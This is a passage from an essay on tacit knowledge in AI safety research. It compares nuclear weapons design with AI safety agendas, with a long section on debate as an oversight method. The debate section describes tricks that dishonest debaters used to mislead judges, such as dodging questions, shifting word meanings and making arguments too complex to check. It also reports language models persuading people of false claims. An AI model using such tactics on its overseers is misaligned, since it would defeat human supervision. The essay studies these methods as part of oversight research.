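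MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories. By then designers relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but were pleased if a prediction came within 25 per cent of the explosion's measured size. They said a new designer took five years to become useful. One had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

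Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The new programmes also had to produce nuclear material, which required whole industries, so the years in the table do not measure how long it took to recover the designers' skill. The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on testing. Some of what the original physicists lacked may have been ordinary textbook engineering. And every foreign programme's first test seems to have worked, which counts against the view that the skill is barely transferable.

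The Livermore laboratory in California is closer to a fair test. When it opened in 1952, its staff could read the Los Alamos records and draw on American stocks of nuclear material, but few of them had designed a weapon. Their first two tests failed badly. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, takes this as a sign that they lacked tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so the tests may have failed because the staff's idea was bad.

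A later experiment at Livermore provides contrary evidence. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design on paper but built nothing, so they never faced the practical problems that had occupied most of the staff at Los Alamos.

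Dennis concludes that a country without the tacit knowledge would probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but would not have to give up. He adds that skills can be built into equipment. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction, and now they buy a machine. In the 1980s Iraq tried to make up for missing tacit knowledge with equipment, computer programs and a thorough search of the literature. It had not built a nuclear weapon by 1991, partly because it was short of skilled people and partly because an Israeli air raid had hit its reactor.

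In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) are sceptical of how their colleagues use the term "tacit knowledge". Some scepticism is warranted here too because, as with the TEA laser, the existing record was insufficient, but somebody might have been able to write a better one.

The designers had a great advantage over many researchers because they could hardly dispute whether a bomb had gone off. They lost this advantage when the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. Staff began to trust their computer programs more, and one recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, the designers learned from an explosion that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

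### The cost of finding it again

An invented example shows how much the cost of rediscovery can vary. Suppose a paper on post-training leaves out ten settings, and each has three plausible values. A newcomer guesses a value for all ten, then tries the two alternatives for each setting while leaving the others alone. That takes

1 + (10 × 2) = 21 runs.

At six hours a run, she needs 126 hours, or a little over five days on one machine.

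Her method works only if the settings don't affect each other. If they interact in pairs, she also has to try, for each pair, the four combinations in which both settings differ from her first guess. The 45 pairs add 180 runs, bringing the total to 50 days. If all ten settings interact, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which would take one machine about 40 years. A thousand machines could finish in 15 days if she could pay for them, and a clever search would need fewer runs. The author could have made the search unnecessary with a ten-line table.

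Unclear results add to the cost. Suppose that runs with identical settings differ from one another by a typical amount σ, and that she is looking for an improvement of size δ. By a standard rule of thumb, she has to run each version about

16 × (σ/δ)²

times to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If σ and δ are equal, her 21 runs become 336, and five days become twelve weeks.

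Suppose a researcher has to choose between three problems that look equally promising. Only one is worth solving, and she needs three years to find out whether she has picked it. If she picks at random, she will waste three years on average and six at worst. More machines may not help much, because somebody still has to work out whether each problem was worth solving. If nobody can tell even after three years, she cannot make up for her lack of judgement by trial and error.

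How quickly and clearly a newcomer finds out that she is wrong therefore matters more than how many facts she is missing. This is also why the kind of tacit knowledge she lacks, whether relational, somatic or collective, does not directly determine how much its absence hinders her. A relational fact may take one sentence to state, yet a newcomer who hasn't been told it may need years to find it.

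### Debate on paper

The debate agenda is a useful test case because it includes theory, experiments on people and experiments on models. It began with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems to play a debate game. The systems take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

Their argument that honesty should win comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a dishonest debater claims a false result for a calculation that is too long for the judge to check. The honest debater asks for the calculation's state at the halfway point. If the starting point is right and the result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, so she challenges that half and asks the same question about it. After n rounds, a dispute over 2ⁿ steps narrows to a single step, which the judge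 can check. A calculation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

Debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE if the players are perfect, even when the judge can do only a modest amount of computing. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof does not show whether people can play the game.

### Debates between people

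In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with human debaters in place of AI systems. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes what went wrong and how the team changed the rules each time. They used short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one by any means. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

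At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters, and the team planned to have online workers judge the transcripts, but the workers tended to rush. Even when the team brought in clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spend about an hour judging, the debates did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters kept the judge away from the weak part of their case by dodging questions, pretending not to understand them or asking new ones.

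The team therefore made each round narrower. The debaters had to pick one disputed claim, the next round covered only that claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This exposed a worse problem: the dishonest debater could change what his words meant. In one debate he argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water level need not rise. If it means the ice and the air together, it displaces the same amount as before. He used whichever meaning suited the part of his argument under attack, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the switch.

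The team added cross-examination to stop this. A debater may question a copy of her opponent from an earlier point in the debate, who doesn't know what has happened since. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debater who claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He splits his five into two groups and says that two of them lie "between 5 and 10", which is true only if he includes 5. His opponent asks a copy of him what "between" means. If the copy leaves out 5, the claim about that group is false. If it includes 5, she can point out that he has counted 5 in both groups. If different copies give different answers, she can show the judge the contradiction.

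In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which most computer scientists believe is a larger class. But nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had people go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. This works only if both debaters act in good faith.

The next problem was an argument too complicated for either debater. Elizabeth Barnes found an example while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the flaw.

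An honest debater who doesn't know where the flaws are has to choose at random which half of the argument to challenge. If the flaws are spread evenly, each choice leaves about half of them in the part still under discussion. If there are a thousand flaws at the start, about one is left after ten rounds. If the argument is long enough to need many more rounds, she will probably end up arguing about a correct step.

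### What the rules leave out

Barnes and colleagues wrote down far more about their failures than most researchers do, so what is still missing from their account is informative.

The designers had to know which questions made a good test. They list six criteria, including that attentive judges often get the question wrong and that it has only one right answer. Several questions seemed to meet the criteria until somebody tried to build a case for the wrong answer and the team noticed that the questions were ambiguous. They also dropped a question about a slinky because nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation for what it does in videos. This is relational knowledge, and a newcomer who reads the account can copy the procedure.

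The account is less helpful on the choice of physics. The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could see only in short quotations. They preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts, as people supervising a very capable AI would. A newcomer can read that reason, but to apply it to a new kind of question, she has to decide which features of a future problem an experiment must imitate. She would probably learn how to decide this from other researchers in the area, which makes the knowledge partly collective.

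Debaters needed to be good at inventing ways to deceive the judge. The account describes several of their tricks, but reading about those doesn't teach anyone to invent new ones. A newcomer could learn by practising, since she would know within minutes whether she had fooled the judge. If what she acquires is tacit, it is closer to the individual, intellectual kind that Soler and Zwart describe than to bodily knowledge.

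The instructions told judges to assume that one debater never lies, so that any clear lie loses the debate and anything both sides accept is true. They also told judges what to conclude when a debater concedes an objection, but the designers were "pretty sure" that this part was wrong. A debater's reasons for conceding depend on how he expects the judge to react, and the judge's reaction should depend on those reasons. A newcomer who followed the instructions exactly would therefore repeat a mistake the designers already suspected. Experienced judges may have had a better method that nobody wrote down, or nobody may have known one, as with the laser builders who copied the short lead.

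Readers of the account could still contribute. The designers had suggested another version of cross-examination, in which a debater challenges a suspicious answer and wins if her partner can tell which of two answers came from the opponent's partner. One commenter pointed out that a dishonest team with less than an even chance of convincing the judge should always issue a challenge, because a blind guess wins half the time. The commenter worked this out from the published rules, which suggests that designing debate rules doesn't depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. However, people who comment on an alignment forum already know something about the subject.

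Researchers also had to turn scattered ideas into an agenda that others could follow. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* says that human-moderated debate between AI systems grew gradually out of the 2018 proposal and related work by several people. The speaker credits a colleague with helping to write it up as "a coherent thing".

### Debates between models

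Later work used language models as debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue for two possible answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time and model judges 76 per cent. Without a debate, the figures were 60 and 48 per cent, so the model judges did no better than chance. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. The models are now well out of date, but the experiment showed that debate could work in practice as well as in a proof.

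The 88 per cent comes from the kind of task that the OpenAI team had moved away from, although it looks close to the target they had set. In Khan's experiment the judge lacked facts that a debater could quote, whereas in the physics debates the judge lacked the concepts needed to understand the facts. Researchers who disagree about which gap matters more could draw different conclusions about the agenda from the same number.

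Khan and colleagues also published the format of their debates, including a version with the two answers in the opposite order. Other teams can use this version to check whether a model judge picks an answer just because it comes first. Someone who had never used a model as a judge might not think of this check, but could copy it from the paper.

Theorists have returned to the problem of arguments too complicated for either debater. In 2025 researchers sketched a safety case for debate, meaning a structured argument that a system trained this way would be safe to use. They relied on new debate rules that they believed avoid the problem, as long as small changes in an argument's input probabilities don't change its result much. They also assumed that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that matter. The sketch states both assumptions explicitly, but it is hard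 to tell from it whether a particular question satisfies them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which language models tried to persuade people of true or false claims in conversation. When people were unsure of their answers, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. No opponent challenged the model, so the experiment doesn't test debate, but it suggests that an unsure judge has little protection of her own against false claims and would depend almost entirely on the honest debater.

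### Comparing the four agendas

The ratings below are inferences from the available evidence, since nobody has given newcomers the full record of any of these agendas and watched what happened. "High" means that newcomers would probably get stuck or lose years without that kind of knowledge, "moderate" that they would lose months, and "low" that they would soon recover. Confidence refers to the rating, so a high rating can have low confidence.

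| Agenda | Kind | Dependence | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Relational | Moderate | Huang and colleagues rebuilt an older system without its authors but had to guess some details | Medium |
| | Somatic | Low | People found failures by reading the output, and simple programs could catch the same failures again | Medium |
| | Collective | High | AI agents found good methods, but people had chosen the failures and the tests | Low |
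| Interpretability | Relational | Moderate | Over 90 per cent of 30 pieces of research failed a reproducibility check, often for ordinary reasons | Medium |
| | Somatic | Low | Models group features about as well as people do on simple graphs, though they read some graphs badly | Medium |
| | Collective | Moderate | Researchers found only two of a model's ten "most interesting" graphs interesting | Low |
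| Debate | Relational | Moderate | A reader found a flaw in the published rules, but the rules included an instruction that the designers doubted | Medium |
| | Somatic | Low | Debaters can practise and get a verdict within minutes | Low |
| | Collective | High | Teams chose different tests to stand in for supervising a stronger AI | Low |
| Agent foundations | Relational | High | Outsiders complained that they did not know what MIRI had tried or how it had turned out | Low |
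| | Somatic | Low | The work needs no particular bodily skill, though a theorist's intuition may be hard to state | Medium |
| | Collective | High | No experiment shows when a model has lost the original problem, so theorists ask each other | Low |

The rating for relational knowledge in post-training has the best support, because Huang and colleagues came close to carrying out the test. They succeeded using papers and code, but their job was easier because the system was several years old by then and its field had learned a good deal since. A team that inherited a company's current recipe would have more to work out, though it would also have the company's internal notes. The rating doesn't cover outsiders who have only the public reports, because the test assumes the full record.

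All four ratings for collective knowledge have low confidence, partly because a fair test is hard to design. If newcomers chose different problems from the original researchers, they might have missed something the researchers knew, or they might have had better taste. The experiment in which models tried to predict safety researchers' preferences has the same limitation, because it measures only agreement with the researchers, who may be wrong. A stronger test would follow both groups until results came in, which would take years for some choices.

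Interpretability has a lower collective rating than debate because newcomers can check more of their judgement themselves, often within a day. They cannot learn from these checks which explanations other researchers care about, but they have reliable results to build on while they find out. Debate researchers can check just as quickly whether an honest debater wins a particular game, but they cannot yet check whether the same rules would work against a debater much cleverer than any person. Barnes and colleagues said that it seemed very hard to be confident of this.

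### Does theory need a different kind of knowledge from experiment?

Experimental agendas may depend on relational knowledge and theoretical ones on collective knowledge. Experiments have hundreds of settings that researchers may forget to mention. Theorists write down their definitions and proofs, and their unwritten knowledge seems to be mostly a sense of which problems matter.

But experimenters rely on collective judgement all the time. For example, a post-training team has to decide when an assistant is being too cautious, and it can't settle that with a training run. Even the weapons designers, with all their measurements, relied on collective judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that no design went into production without intensive review by colleagues, and that senior designers checked how younger ones had interpreted their test results. This judgement is easy to overlook in experimental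 work because a team that can no longer tell which benchmarks are meaningful can still run its code and produce scores.

Theorists also leave out plain facts. A proof may skip a step that everyone in the author's circle finds obvious, and papers rarely mention definitions that the author tried and abandoned. Barnes and colleagues did mention that they suspected their game with cross-examination had no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that every player would be content to keep. A debater has to be predictable to her own copies, so that their answers agree, and unpredictable to an opponent who is also a copy of her. They gave an example based on rock-paper-scissors but no proof. Without this warning, a newcomer might have spent months looking for an equilibrium.

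An unwritten detail can set researchers back further in theory than in experiment, because the gap is harder to notice. If a paper on post-training leaves out a setting, a newcomer's first run may fail within hours, so she at least knows that something is missing. If a theorist leaves out that an approach failed and why, the next person to try it has no warning. Agent foundations probably has fewer such details than post-training, but each may take far longer to rediscover. MIRI's researchers could have spared outsiders some of that work by writing an account like the OpenAI team's, which described each format that failed and the trick that had defeated it.
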